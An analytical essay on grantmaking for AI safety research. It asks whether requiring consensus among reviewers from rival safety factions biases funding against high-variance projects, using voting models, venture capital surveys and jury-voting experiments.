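# Does Consensus Vetting Make AI Safety Funding Too Cautious?

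## Consensus, variance and the AI safety portfolio

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Philanthropists pay for much of it, and they choose among proposals from people who disagree about where the danger lies and what would reduce it. Under consensus vetting, a project gets money only if every judge, or every camp of judges, accepts it. The rule's appeal is that it blocks any project an informed person on the panel thinks foolish or dangerous, but it may also block the few projects that would have done the most good.

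Suppose a research team asks for $3 million to spend two years working with a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable models, on methods for keeping its next model under human control. One judge thinks the project is vital because only work on the newest models can show whether such methods hold up. A second, a theorist, expects any method tuned on today's models to fail once systems become much smarter than people, and so thinks the project is useless. A third, who wants frontier development to stop, thinks it is harmful because it would give the company a reputation for safety and help it carry on.

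### What each approval rule does with the proposal

Suppose the panel's five judges score the company project 10, 7, 4, 3 and 1 out of 10. The theorist gave the 4 and the judge who wants a halt gave the 1. Judges vote for anything they score 6 or more. All five give a 6 to a rival proposal to maintain a public dataset on the computing power behind new models.

| Rule | What approval requires | Company project | Dataset |
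|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity rule | Every judge votes for it | Fails | Passes |
| Right to block | No judge objects; silence lets it pass | Fails if anyone objects | Passes |
| Majority rule | More than half vote for it | Fails (2 of 5) | Passes |
| Averaging rule | The mean score reaches a line, here 5.5 | Fails (5.0) | Passes (6.0) |
| Champion rule | One judge strongly supports it, here with 9 or more | Passes | Fails |

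The unanimity rule and the right to block are both forms of consensus vetting, but they treat indifference differently. A theorist who thinks the company project merely useless might neither support it nor object. The project would then fail under unanimity, which requires every judge's support, whereas a right to block stops a project only if a judge objects. If the judge who wants a halt left the panel, the project could therefore pass under a right to block but would still fail under unanimity.

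The dataset fails under the champion rule because nobody loves it, so the rule is not simply a laxer standard. The rule is common in venture capital. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020) surveyed 35 large American firms for *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*. At the seed stage, when a start-up raises its first money, 60% of them let a single partner make an investment whatever the others thought, and another 30% did so unless a colleague vetoed it. The same firms required more agreement at later stages. In AI safety, the closest thing to a veto held by several camps seems to have been a misunderstanding. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), early messages to the fund's evaluators wrongly described a panel of outside organisations as able to veto grants, when the panel was purely advisory.

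### Variance, harm, novelty and disagreement

People who call a funder timid usually mean that it avoids risk, but "risk" is too broad a term. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, distinguish a preventive sense, the possibility of something bad, from a speculative sense, the possibility of good or bad results. A research ethics board uses the word in the preventive sense, while a science funder that advertises for risky projects means the speculative one.

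The speculative sense is close to outcome variance, the spread of a project's possible results. A systematic review of published medical trials has almost none, because the researchers know they can finish and publish it. Possible harm depends on whether any of those results are below zero. A project with even odds of yielding 0 or 10 has the same variance as one with even odds of yielding −5 or +5, but a sensible funder would treat them differently. Franzoni and Stephan think outright losses are rare in science, because failed research mostly leaves a field unchanged. That is less reassuring for AI safety, where the judge who scored the company project at 1 was predicting damage and may be right.

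Novelty is different from risk, since continuing an old line of work can be the risky choice. Franzoni and Stephan give the example of the immunologist James Allison, who kept working on antibodies that block CTLA-4, a molecule that restrains the immune system's attack on tumours. Persisting was risky because other immune therapies for cancer had disappointed or caused serious side effects, clinicians were sceptical and drug companies had lost interest. Allison continued with a small biotechnology firm, the drug was approved in 2011, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. In *Funding risky research*, Franzoni (2023) argues more generally that many lines of research are risky because people have tried them many times and failed.

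Reviewer disagreement is the last of the four, and the only one that consensus vetting acts on directly. Five judges can agree that a project has a one in ten chance of a great result, and if they care about expected value they may all vote for it despite its high outcome variance. They can also disagree sharply about the worth of a project whose result is certain. So the claim that consensus removes high-variance projects needs a further premise, either that judges also disagree about these projects or that individual judges score projects lower for being uncertain.

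The best direct evidence that disagreement between judges is different from variance in outcomes comes from start-ups. Gius (2024), in *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, used scores from 67 venture competitions with 2,650 entrants, each scored by at least three judges. Among start-ups with the same average score, those whose judges disagreed more went on to raise more money, earn more revenue and more often reach a successful sale or listing, but they were no more likely to fail. If disagreement only signalled a wider spread of outcomes, they should also have failed more often.

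This may not carry over well to AI safety. Gius's explanation is that competitors quickly copy an idea everybody accepts, so lasting profit goes to founders whom others doubted. But a good safety method is just as useful when everyone adopts it. The study therefore supports distinguishing disagreement from variance more than it supports funding whatever safety researchers disagree about.

### When variance has value

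Ten projects that are each certain to yield 1 unit of benefit have an expected total of 10, and so do ten independent projects that each have a 10% chance of yielding 10 units and otherwise yield nothing. The chance that all ten risky projects fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the second set has about a 65% chance of producing at least one large success, which the first set cannot produce.

If results add up, so that ten small improvements are worth one large one, neither set is better. If the field needs one breakthrough, and small results never accumulate into it, the long shots are better, even at worse odds. With a 5% chance each, their expected total halves to 5, but the chance of at least one success is still 40%. Variance hurts, however, if safety requires ten separate safeguards and a gap in any of them is enough for disaster. Ten sure projects would close every gap, while ten long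 shots at 10% each would do so about once in ten billion tries.

The 65% figure assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently. If all ten depend on one premise about how AI systems will behave, and that premise has a 10% chance of being true, the chance of at least one success falls to 10%, though the expected total is still 10. A funder looking for a breakthrough therefore has a reason to spread money over groups with different premises, and a rule that approves only projects every group accepts may well make that harder.

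Caution can also lower expected value. Returns are heavy-tailed when a few projects produce most of the total. Franzoni and Stephan describe research results as skewed in this way, and Malenko and colleagues cite evidence that more than half of venture-backed start-ups fail completely while a few earn enormous returns. A funder in such a field who turns down a 10% chance of 50 units of value for a sure 1 unit gives up 4 units on average, whether or not anybody needs a breakthrough. *Catching outliers*, a later version of the venture capital paper by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, shows that a champion rule is optimal in its model when project values are sufficiently heavy-tailed, and that more consensus is better when they are not.

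A portfolio full of safe projects is therefore too cautious only if choosing them meant giving up expected value or a breakthrough that the field needed. Factions within AI safety disagree about whether the field needs a breakthrough at all.

### The factions and their doubts about each other

A safety faction is a group of people who agree on what the main danger is and which work helps. Many people belong to more than one faction, and any way of dividing the field into factions is partly a matter of taste.

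The largest body of technical work is empirical. Researchers test current models, study their internals, and build safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to evade them. *AI discourse analyzed*, a study of essays and social media posts, identifies a cluster it labels the "pragmatic safety establishment", whose members expect catastrophic risks within years but regard them as tractable problems of engineering and governance. On that view, progress is cumulative and a steady portfolio looks reasonable. Empirical researchers tend to doubt that theory developed with little contact with real models will ever apply to them.

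Researchers in agent foundations use mathematics to study what it means for a system to have goals, and under what conditions a very capable one would continue to accept correction. They often share the opinion that *AI discourse analyzed* ascribes to the "high p(doom)ers", people who put a high probability on AI causing catastrophe: current alignment techniques are superficial patches that will fail at superhuman levels of intelligence. Someone who believes this would see very little value in ten more patches, and might value a single theoretical advance far more.

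Governance specialists work on standards, inspections, liability and international agreements. They doubt that companies in a race will adopt costly safeguards just because researchers have invented them. They disagree about how far to rely on voluntary commitments, and on this question some overlap with the faction that wants to halt frontier development. In a post titled *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Max Tegmark divides the field into those who would "race to superintelligence safely" and those who would not race. He associates the first camp with self-regulation and the second with binding standards like those for medicines.

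Tegmark belongs firmly to the second camp, and few people in the first would accept the label. Responses to a small poll of Effective Altruism Forum users, which a commenter quoted beneath the post, seem to fit the two camps less neatly. Of 39 respondents, 13% wanted artificial general intelligence never to exist, 26% wanted a pause now, 21% wanted a pause if some trigger occurred, and 31% preferred other regulation.

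The sharpest disagreement is over Anthropic, a frontier AI company that former OpenAI staff founded out of concern for safety. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, people close to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky tend to see Anthropic as hypocritical for advancing the technology it warns about. People close to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, tend to see it as a cautious company that can do research only possible at the frontier and set a standard for its rivals. This dispute applies directly to the imaginary company project.

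Another camp studies fairness and present harms, and grew out of work on racial bias in facial recognition and prison sentencing tools. In Justen's account, its members ask why speculative dangers get so much attention while people are already being harmed. Many of them would not call their work AI safety, and many safety funders would agree. Whether their work counts as AI safety matters for consensus vetting, because adding a camp to the panel can only shrink the set of projects that everyone accepts.

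### How much money there is, and what it does to the cost of a mistake

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the small funding platform Manifund keeps up to date, lists forecasts for thirteen funders that add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025. These numbers are rough because some grants pass through two funders and appear twice, several entries are targets, and the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate for a programme that had published no list of grants by November.

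More than half of the total comes from one organisation, Coefficient Giving. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reports committing $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. A veto at a small fund does the field little harm because the rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, but a veto at the dominant funder would do far more. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) concedes that the organisation has blind spots which other funders could correct, and that it was slow to see how advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety work.

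Much more money may be coming. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who posts as lukeprog, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. The technology news site TNW reports a projection of $37 billion a year in new giving from the wealth of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees, though that figure covers all causes, including global health.

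The amount of money available affects whether a funder loses more by making bad grants (errors of commission) or by refusing good ones (errors of omission). The loss from either error depends on what the money would otherwise have achieved. Suppose a project has an expected value of 6. When money is scarce and the next best use of the grant is worth 5, refusing the project loses 1, while funding a worthless project loses 5. When money is plentiful and the next best use is worth only 2, refusing the good project loses 4, while funding the worthless one loses 2. In the second case, a rule designed to prevent bad grants guards against the smaller loss.

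The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the worst project is merely worthless. A harmful project can do any amount of harm, and plentiful money does not limit it. It is also easy to exaggerate how plentiful the money is. Coefficient Giving put climate philanthropy in 2023 at $9–15 billion, about twenty times what AI safety received in 2024 and still roughly five to eight times the 2026 total for AI safety. When the writer Scott Alexander replied to Muehlhauser with five organisations that could absorb another $10 million, part of the answer was that some groups could do good with more money and still fall short of the funder's bar. The next best use of a dollar is therefore probably less valuable than it was, but not worthless.

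Projects also take up researchers' time. If a project fails after two years, a larger budget cannot give a senior researcher those years back. The argument from abundant funding is therefore stronger for bets that mainly need computing power than for bets that would occupy the few people who could lead other projects.

Muehlhauser stresses that grantmakers' time is scarce, and each grantmaker could expect to move more than $30 million in their first year. If that is right, requiring consensus delays other applicants even when no proposal is rejected, because they wait while five judges spend hours reaching agreement on one proposal.

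## How approval thresholds sort projects

On a panel of five, a project needs five supporters under the unanimity rule, three under the majority rule and one under the champion rule. Requiring more supporters keeps out more bad projects but also turns away more good ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out which number is best under which conditions.

They compare three ways of organising a decision. In a hierarchy, each level sees only the proposals that the level below has approved, so a project needs every level's approval. In a polyarchy, a proposal passes from one unit to another until one accepts it, so a single approval is enough. In a committee, all members judge every proposal and a fixed number must approve it. A hierarchy therefore accepts the same projects as a committee that requires unanimity, and a polyarchy the same projects as a committee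 that requires one vote.

### Five judges and two kinds of error

Suppose each of five judges approves a good project with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3, and their mistakes are independent. The chance of a unanimous yes is 0.7^5 for a good project and 0.3^5 for a bad one. The chance of meeting a lower threshold is the sum of the chances of each vote count at or above it.

| Votes needed | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Best threshold when β is |
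|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (unanimity) | 17% | 0.2% | above 12.7 |
| 4 | 53% | 3% | 2.3 to 12.7 |
| 3 (majority) | 84% | 16% | 0.43 to 2.3 |
| 2 | 97% | 47% | 0.08 to 0.43 |
| 1 | 99.8% | 83% | 0.014 to 0.08 |

The last column uses Sah and Stiglitz's measure of how dangerous a pool of proposals is:

β = (number of bad projects × loss from funding one) / (number of good projects × gain from funding one)

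The best threshold maximises the share of good projects approved minus β times the share of bad projects approved. In a pool with four bad projects for every good one, β is 4 if a bad project loses as much as a good one gains, and the panel should require four votes. If a good project gains ten times what a bad one loses, β is 0.4 and two votes are enough. Unanimity is best only if a bad project loses more than about three times what a good one gains. A single vote is best only if a good project gains more than about fifty times what a bad one loses.

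Unanimity therefore suits a funder who faces a poor pool or serious damage from mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that the worse the pool, the more consensus a committee should require. They also show that when a committee grows, the best threshold rises by less than the number of new members, so a funder who adds judges and still requires unanimity moves away from the best threshold. With the same error rates, seven judges would unanimously approve 8% of good projects, and ten would approve 3%.

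In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), the same economists judged that the conditions favouring polyarchies were more plausible. They also noted that an organisation's structure affects which projects are available to it. In grantmaking, for example, researchers who expect one hostile judge to block their proposal may never write it, and the funder's rejection records would not show the loss.

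Hierarchies and polyarchies save judges' time because review stops once the outcome is clear. In the same pool of four bad projects for every good one, a committee of five makes five evaluations per proposal. A hierarchy, where any judge can reject, averages 1.7, and a polyarchy, where any judge can approve, averages 2.5. A funder short of grantmakers could therefore keep a unanimity rule and still review quickly. But it would need about 50 evaluations for each good project it funded, compared with 30 for a majority committee and 13 for a polyarchy, which would also fund most of the bad projects.

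Few funders could afford every project that a single reviewer approves. In a pool of 20 good and 80 bad proposals, the one-vote rule approves about 87, so a funder with money for 20 still has to choose among them. Majority voting also approves too many, about 17 good projects and 13 bad ones. *Organizational Selection of Innovation* (2024) studies how an organisation can pick the best few projects from a larger set. Majority voting does poorly when the budget forces the organisation to be very selective. Averaging scores does better, and adding up each judge's ranking of the projects often does better still, because rankings suffer less when judges misjudge a project's quality. Delegating the choice to an expert beats rankings only when the organisation knows who the right expert is.

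Majority voting performs poorly because yes-or-no votes leave many projects tied and don't show how much a judge likes any of them. The one-vote rule in the table has the same weakness, because a mild yes is enough for approval. A champion rule requires strong support, and judges who know that one vote is enough may reserve it for exceptional projects. Suppose each judge would champion a good project with probability 0.3 and a bad one with probability 0.02. Requiring one champion among five judges then approves 83% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, which is slightly better than majority voting. A champion rule can therefore be selective if judges are rarely enthusiastic about bad projects.

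### Bland and divisive projects

In the examples above, all judges have the same chance of approving a given project. Suppose instead that five judges consider a bland project and a divisive one. Each judge approves the bland project with probability 0.8. One judge approves the divisive project with probability 0.95, and the other four each approve it with probability 0.3. If approval must be unanimous, the bland project passes 33% of the time and the divisive one 0.8%. If a majority is enough, they pass 94% and 34% of the time. If one vote is enough, both almost always pass.

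This comparison exaggerates how much unanimity penalises disagreement, because the divisive project also has less support overall. Its average chance of approval per judge is 0.43. If all five judges approved it with that probability, it would still pass unanimously only 1.5% of the time. Low average support, which other rules also penalise, therefore explains most of the fall from 33% to 0.8%. Uneven support explains only the last part, from 1.5% to 0.8%.

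To see the effect of disagreement alone, hold the average score fixed. If judges vote for anything that scores at least 6, a project passes unanimously exactly when its lowest score is 6 or more. Suppose each judge's score equals the project's average, m, plus an independent error that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The expected lowest score is then

m − c × s

where c depends only on the number of judges. It is 0.85 for three judges, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

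Two projects could both average 7 but differ in how much judges disagree about them. If the first project's scores have a spread of 0.5, its expected lowest score among five judges is 6.4. If the second's have a spread of 2, its expected lowest score is 4.7. When all five judges must give a project at least 6, the first passes 89% of the time and the second 16% of the time. The second would need an average of about 8.3 for its expected lowest score to reach 6. Disagreement therefore lowers a project's expected lowest score, and each judge added to the panel lowers it further.

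A champion rule instead favours projects that judges disagree about, because the expected highest score is m + c × s. The advantage is just as large when the disagreement comes from one judge's mistake.

The penalty is smaller when judges think alike. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the penalty shrinks to c × s × √(1 − ρ), because an error that all the judges share moves every score together and doesn't widen the gap between the lowest score and the rest. For five judges, the penalty falls from 1.16 spreads to 0.82 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.58 at 0.75. Members of one safety faction probably share many errors, so requiring approval from five factions is likely to penalize a disputed project more than requiring it from five members of the same faction. Requiring approval from five factions also gives more protection, since five judges who make the same mistakes are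 not much better than one.

The formula treats disagreement as random, but much of the disagreement between factions is predictable. A judge who wants to halt frontier development will give a low score to nearly every project done with a frontier company. That score will usually be the lowest on the panel, so a unanimity rule in effect lets that judge decide whether those projects are funded.

Real scores suggest that the penalty can be large. *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) uses the internal records of an American start-up accelerator, a programme that gives young companies money and training. Before any interviews, a median of nine judges scored each applicant separately out of 100, and scores for the same company had a standard deviation of 17 points. With nine judges, the formula puts the expected lowest score about 25 points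 below the average. The accelerator screened on average scores and eventually funded 120 companies. If it had screened on the lowest score, almost half of them might never have reached an interview. This comparison does not show whether those companies were better than the others it funded.

### Does a tax on disagreement fall on risky projects?

Consensus vetting penalizes projects that judges disagree about, which is different from penalizing projects with uncertain results. It therefore works against risky projects only if judges disagree more about them.

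There is reason to expect judges to disagree more about the value of long shots than about the value of safer projects. Compare a project that has a 10% chance of yielding 100 units of benefit with one that has an 80% chance of yielding 12.5. Both have an expected value of 10. If judges' probability estimates are off by up to five percentage points either way, they will value the long shot at 5 to 15 and the safer project at about 9.4 to 10.6. The same error in probability produces eight times as much disagreement about value. The argument weakens if judges make smaller errors about small probabilities. If every estimate were off by a tenth of its own size, judges would disagree equally about the two projects. I would not expect errors about unprecedented research to shrink in proportion to the probability, but this is a guess.

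Some disagreement has nothing to do with the project's prospects. Fitzgerald and Ray found that judges scoring alone scored a company 8–11% higher when they shared a gender, an ethnicity or a university with one of its founders. The effect was strongest for companies with no revenue or with first-time founders, where judges had little hard information. It disappeared after joint interviews and group discussion. If the solo scores had decided funding, a unanimity rule would have penalised founders who lacked such a tie to even one judge, and a champion rule would have favoured founders who had a tie to any judge.

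In Gius's venture competition data, start-ups that judges disagreed about were more likely to succeed and no more likely to fail. The link between disagreement and success was strongest for start-ups with unusual propositions, so disagreement may be especially informative about original projects. Together, the two studies suggest that a rule penalising disagreement rejects a mixture of unusual ideas, uncertain bets and projects that judges disagree about because of personal preference.

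### Averages and the top of the scale

An averaging rule does not penalize disagreement among reviewers. A project with scores of 10, 7 and 4 does as well as one with three 7s, because both average 7. A funder who worries about losing disputed projects could therefore replace consensus with averaging, without going as far as a champion rule.

A capped scale limits how far enthusiasts can offset critics. When the pass mark is 8 out of 10, an enthusiast can score a project at most two points above it, while a critic who gives a 1 scores it seven points below. With one such critic on a panel of five, the other four must average 9.75 for the project to pass. With two, the project fails even if the other three give it a 10, since the mean is only 6.4. Raising the pass mark brings averaging closer to giving any two judges a veto.

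The cap matters most when a few projects are worth far more than the rest. The company project that scored 10, 7, 4, 3 and 1 had a mean of 5.0 and missed the threshold of 5.5. If its supporter thought it worth twice as much as an ordinary 10 and could have given it a 20, the mean would have been 7.0. A score of 12.5 would have been enough to reach the threshold. Adding up rankings has a similar limit, since a judge can only rank a project first, however far ahead of the others it seems. An open-ended scale removes the limit but makes it easy for one judge to determine the outcome by exaggerating.

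### Why venture capitalists let one partner decide

Venture capital firms have strong reasons to get this right, and most of the large ones that Malenko and colleagues surveyed let a single partner make seed investments. Nearly two-thirds of the 55 firms contacted answered the survey. Some firms let colleagues veto a seed investment, but the veto seems to have been mostly a formality, because in 90% of firms an enthusiastic champion was enough in practice. The share of firms that let one partner decide regardless of the others was 60% at the seed stage, 20% at the next stage, and lower still for mature companies. The 2020 draft describes the rules for later stages as majority or unanimity, whereas the version accepted for publication in 2024 mentions majority voting.

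The same firms changed their rule as companies matured, so the difference cannot be explained only by some firms being bolder than others. Returns also changed with stage. In the draft's data on individual funding rounds, at least three quarters of seed investments returned nothing, while the top 1% returned about 125 times the money or more. In the latest rounds, the median investment returned 0.3 times the money, and the top 1% returned about 20 times or more.

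The survey covers only large firms, and smaller ones may do well with other rules. In *Venture Firm Investment Decisions* (2010), a venture capitalist describes and favours a small partnership's practice of deciding unanimously without ever voting. The venture capitalist adds that several models work, depending on a firm's size, the stage at which it invests and how closely all the partners are involved. Agreement among a few colleagues who talk constantly is different from five separate scores that all meet a threshold.

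Malenko and colleagues explain the champion rule with a model in which a project's value is the sum of many characteristics:

V = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_M

A project's characteristics might include its technology, founders and market. Each partner sees one characteristic perfectly and knows only the general distribution of the others. The average project is not worth its cost, so the firm invests only if enough partners vote for it. When fewer votes are needed, each partner demands a better signal before voting yes.

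The result depends on whether exceptional projects are exceptional in one respect or in several. If the characteristics have heavy tails, a very large total almost always comes from one enormous component. If two strangers have $2 billion between them, for example, one of them probably has nearly all of it, whereas two strangers whose heights add up to 4.1 metres are probably both tall. When start-up quality resembles wealth, the best company is extraordinary in one respect and ordinary in the others. The partner who sees that strength votes yes, but most of the others see nothing special, so any rule that needs two or more votes will reject some of these companies.

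In the draft's numerical example, five partners see five of a project's 20 characteristics, each drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Half of all projects fail whatever their quality. The model sets the scale so that the champion rule accepts only 1% of proposals, far fewer than the one-vote rule in the five-judge example. A fund that makes 25 investments then has the following chances of at least one tenfold return:

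| Rule | Chance that one investment returns tenfold | Chance of at least one in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Champion | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| Majority | 0.9% | 20.2% |
| Unanimity | 0.65% | 15% |

In this example, the champion rule also gives the highest average payoff, despite its extra variance. Majority voting does only slightly better than unanimity, so a funder who switched to it from unanimity would recover only a small part of the upside.

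These percentages come from the 2020 draft and depend on its chosen inputs. According to the draft, treating the partners' signals as independent exaggerates the gap between the rules. The later versions keep the draft's conclusion about heavy tails.

With light tails, such as those of a normal distribution, an exceptional project is usually good in many respects, so several partners will see something they like and the champion rule loses its advantage. The rule also fails when partners have pet projects, which the model represents by letting each partner give extra weight to the characteristic they personally see. If the extra weight is large enough, partners champion too many poor projects, and some rule that requires more votes does better.

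If partners shared exactly the same aims and could talk freely, they would tell each other what they knew and would not need a voting rule. Voting matters once their aims or beliefs differ enough to make their reports unreliable, but if they differ too much, the champion rule is no longer best. The case for the champion rule therefore applies when partners differ moderately, and nobody has measured how much the members of an AI safety funding panel differ.

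In a partial test with real companies, Fitzgerald and Ray compared 48 companies that the accelerator funded for their high average scores with 63 that it rejected but would have funded based on each company's highest score. The companies chosen by average were 11 percentage points less likely to go out of business. Among the 79 companies with a recorded later valuation, those the accelerator would have chosen by highest score were worth roughly 45% more, though the statistical evidence for this difference is weak.

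A champion rule that increases outcome variance would produce this pattern. But only the companies chosen by average score received the accelerator's money and training, which may partly explain why more of them survived. The others also necessarily had lower average scores, so their extra failures need not come from disagreement. These results can therefore be consistent with Gius, who compared start-ups with the same average score. The valuations leave out many failed companies, so they overstate the performance of whichever group had more failures.

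### Whether alignment research meets the conditions

Alignment research, the technical work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, has no equivalent of a return multiple. Venture capitalists can see the heavy tail in thousands of priced outcomes, but alignment funders have to infer it from scientific research in general, where returns appear skewed, or from their own view of whether the field needs a breakthrough. Someone who expects safety to come from many modest safeguards has little reason to adopt a champion rule because of this model.

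The way a project's merits combine matters as much as the tail. In the venture model they add up, so one overwhelming strength can make up for several weaknesses. The merits of a safety method may multiply instead. If a technique works very well on current models but can't work on much more capable ones, or if no company will ever use it, it contributes almost nothing to controlling those systems. When one judge spots a fatal flaw like this, other judges' enthusiasm about the project's other merits can't offset it. For such projects, requiring agreement from the relevant specialists makes sense even if nobody expects any harm.

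The objection is weaker for exploratory research. A theoretical project may fail at its stated aim and still produce a concept that other researchers use, and a small grant can show whether an apparent flaw is fatal. Such projects resemble seed investments, where a firm puts in a little money and decides later whether to continue. A $3 million project inside a frontier company looks more like a later funding round, when most venture firms want wider agreement.

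The model also assumes that judges know different things. This is true of some panels, where a security engineer may know whether an experiment is feasible and a governance specialist whether regulators would use the result. But the supporter of the company project and the theorist who doubts it disagree on a single question, whether methods developed on today's models will work on later ones. When judges have equally good but noisy estimates of the same quantity, an average uses all of them, while a champion rule selects the most optimistic.

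Avoiding pet projects is probably the hardest condition to meet. In the model, partners may overweight their own signal because of career interests or because they doubt their colleagues' judgment. Safety factions doubt each other's judgment too. An empirical researcher who thinks most theory is irrelevant and a theorist who thinks most experiments are superficial could each sincerely champion weak proposals from their own side. Enthusiasm from outside a project's usual faction would be better evidence, because it is less likely to come from a premise shared with the applicants.

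Finally, venture investors can lose no more than they invest. Malenko and colleagues also apply their model to projects with a heavy tail of losses, and the conclusion reverses. A disaster usually comes from one terrible characteristic, which only one partner may see. If the partners together can see every characteristic, unanimity is the only rule certain to reject the most extreme disasters. The model does not settle which voting rule to use when both tails are heavy, as they appear to be for the company project if one takes both its supporter and its fiercest critic seriously.

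## How judges vote when one vote can decide

The table of five judges assumed that each approves a good project with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3, whatever the rule. The experience of the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson suggests that judges vote differently when the rule changes. Promising start-ups, some of which later succeeded, often fell short of the votes its committee required, so the firm decided that one yes would be enough. *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, by Piezunka and Schilke, reports that the firm's partners then became much less willing to vote yes, and that the new rule did not have the effect the managers wanted. One firm's experience could have many explanations, but the theory of jury voting predicts this reluctance to vote yes.

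### Voting yes despite private doubts

Under unanimity, a judge's vote changes the outcome only if every other judge has voted yes. A judge can therefore ignore all other cases and ask how good the project is likely to be if the other four judges approve of it. Theorists call this strategic voting. Feddersen and Pesendorfer, in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), applied it to jurors who all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent.

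The same reasoning applies to grants. Suppose a pool has four bad projects for every good one. For a judge with an unfavourable impression of a project, the odds that it is good are 1/4 × 3/7, which is a chance of about 10%. Each honest yes from a colleague multiplies those odds by 7/3, so if all four colleagues have voted yes, the chance rises to 76%. If a bad project loses as much as a good one gains, the judge should then vote yes despite the doubts.

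But colleagues can reason this way too, which makes their yes votes less informative. In the model's equilibrium, where no judge gains by voting differently, judges with a favourable impression always vote yes, and those with an unfavourable one do so about 19% of the time. The panel then approves 25% of good projects, up from 17% under honest voting, and 1.5% of bad ones, up from 0.2%. This makes unanimity less cautious, but it also raises the share of bad projects among approvals from 5% to 20%.

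When approval must be unanimous, twelve strategic judges approve 21% of good projects and 1.9% of bad ones. If only eight votes were required, the same judges would approve 74% of good projects and 1.4% of bad ones. Requiring unanimity therefore leads judges to reject more good projects and approve more bad ones, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer found for juries.

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory on groups of three and six people. Under a unanimity rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. The theory was worse at predicting group decisions. It implied that larger groups under this rule would convict the innocent more often, but groups of six did so less often than groups of three.

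### Why talking first may not help rival factions

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) replies that the jury model omits two features of real trials, mistrials and discussion among jurors. If acquittal must also be unanimous, a juror's vote can decide the outcome not only when everyone else votes to convict, but also when everyone else votes to acquit, because a single vote to convict then causes a mistrial. Coughlan models discussion as a non-binding straw poll before the real vote. With either feature, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

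Discussion helps because judges who share the same aims and report their impressions honestly end up with the same evidence. They will then usually agree on what to do, so nobody needs to guess what a colleague's vote means. A funder can also imitate a mistrial by sending a disputed proposal back for revision or to new judges. If a single no vote means final rejection, the part of Coughlan's defence that relies on mistrials doesn't apply.

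Honest conversation is harder when judges have different standards. Suppose a lenient judge will approve any project with at least a 30% chance of being good, while a strict one requires 90%. In the same pool, a project has a 95% chance if all five impressions are favourable and a 76% chance if only four are, so the strict judge will block it if anyone reports doubts. A lenient judge who has doubts therefore gains by hiding them, because this changes the outcome only when the other four impressions are favourable, and in that case the lenient judge wants the project to pass. Once the strict judge realises this, they have little reason to trust the lenient judge's praise.

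Safety factions differ in their goals as well as their strictness. The judge who wants to halt frontier development objects to the company project even if it works, so that judge has no reason to follow four colleagues who voted yes after considering only whether it would work. Strategic voting therefore probably loosens the unanimity rule least on panels of rival factions, where the rule already rejects the most projects.

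Gerardi and Yariv find in *Deliberative Voting* that if judges can communicate without restriction, every voting threshold short of unanimity allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. After discussion, judges may all vote the same way, and then no single judge can change the result by switching their vote unless the rule requires unanimity. For a panel that talks freely, whether one member can stop a project may therefore matter more than whether approval takes three votes or four.

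### How much voters adjust

Strategic reasoning also explains why partners might become reluctant to vote yes when one yes is enough to fund a project. A yes then changes the outcome only if everyone else has voted no. A judge with a favourable impression would put the chance that the project is good at 37%, but knowing that four others had honestly voted no would lower that to 2%.

Piezunka and Schilke ran ten experiments to test whether people respond to the threshold. Most of the roughly 3,450 participants were working professionals at online seminars on venture capital. Participants acted as partners in a venture firm and voted on nine start-ups after reading a short profile of each. The start-ups were real companies from the accelerator Y Combinator, with their identities disguised. In most of the experiments, the researchers randomly varied the number of votes that would decide an investment.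 The table gives five of the comparisons, with effect sizes in standard deviations.

| Participants | Rules compared | Average yes votes out of nine | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 business students | One yes needed, or two | 2.86, or 3.89 | 0.82 |
| 410 seminar participants | One yes needed, or three | 3.49, or 4.48 | 0.71 |
| 355 seminar participants | One yes needed, or two | 4.04, or 4.58 | 0.39 |
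| 328 who could also abstain | One yes needed, or two | 3.67, or 4.16 | 0.36 |
| 232 seminar participants | Three noes to reject, or one | 4.66, or 5.26 | 0.39 |

People consistently voted yes more often when the rule made approval harder. The researchers pooled the two classroom experiments (50 teams, 239 people) to see how far this offset the effect of the rules. The number of investments teams made did not differ significantly between the one-vote and two-vote rules (p = 0.09). Piezunka and Schilke conclude that changes in voting substantially counteracted the change in threshold, but 50 teams are too few to show that the threshold had no effect.

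The business students' average votes allow a rough estimate of how much of a rule change's intended effect remains after judges adjust their votes. Suppose five judges vote independently and find every start-up equally attractive. At the students' yes rate under the two-vote rule, they would approve 72% of start-ups. A one-vote rule would raise this to 94% if they kept voting the same way, but only to 85% at the lower yes rate students showed under that rule. About 60% of the intended increase therefore remains. By the same calculation, about 40% of the intended reduction remains when the rule changes from one vote to two.

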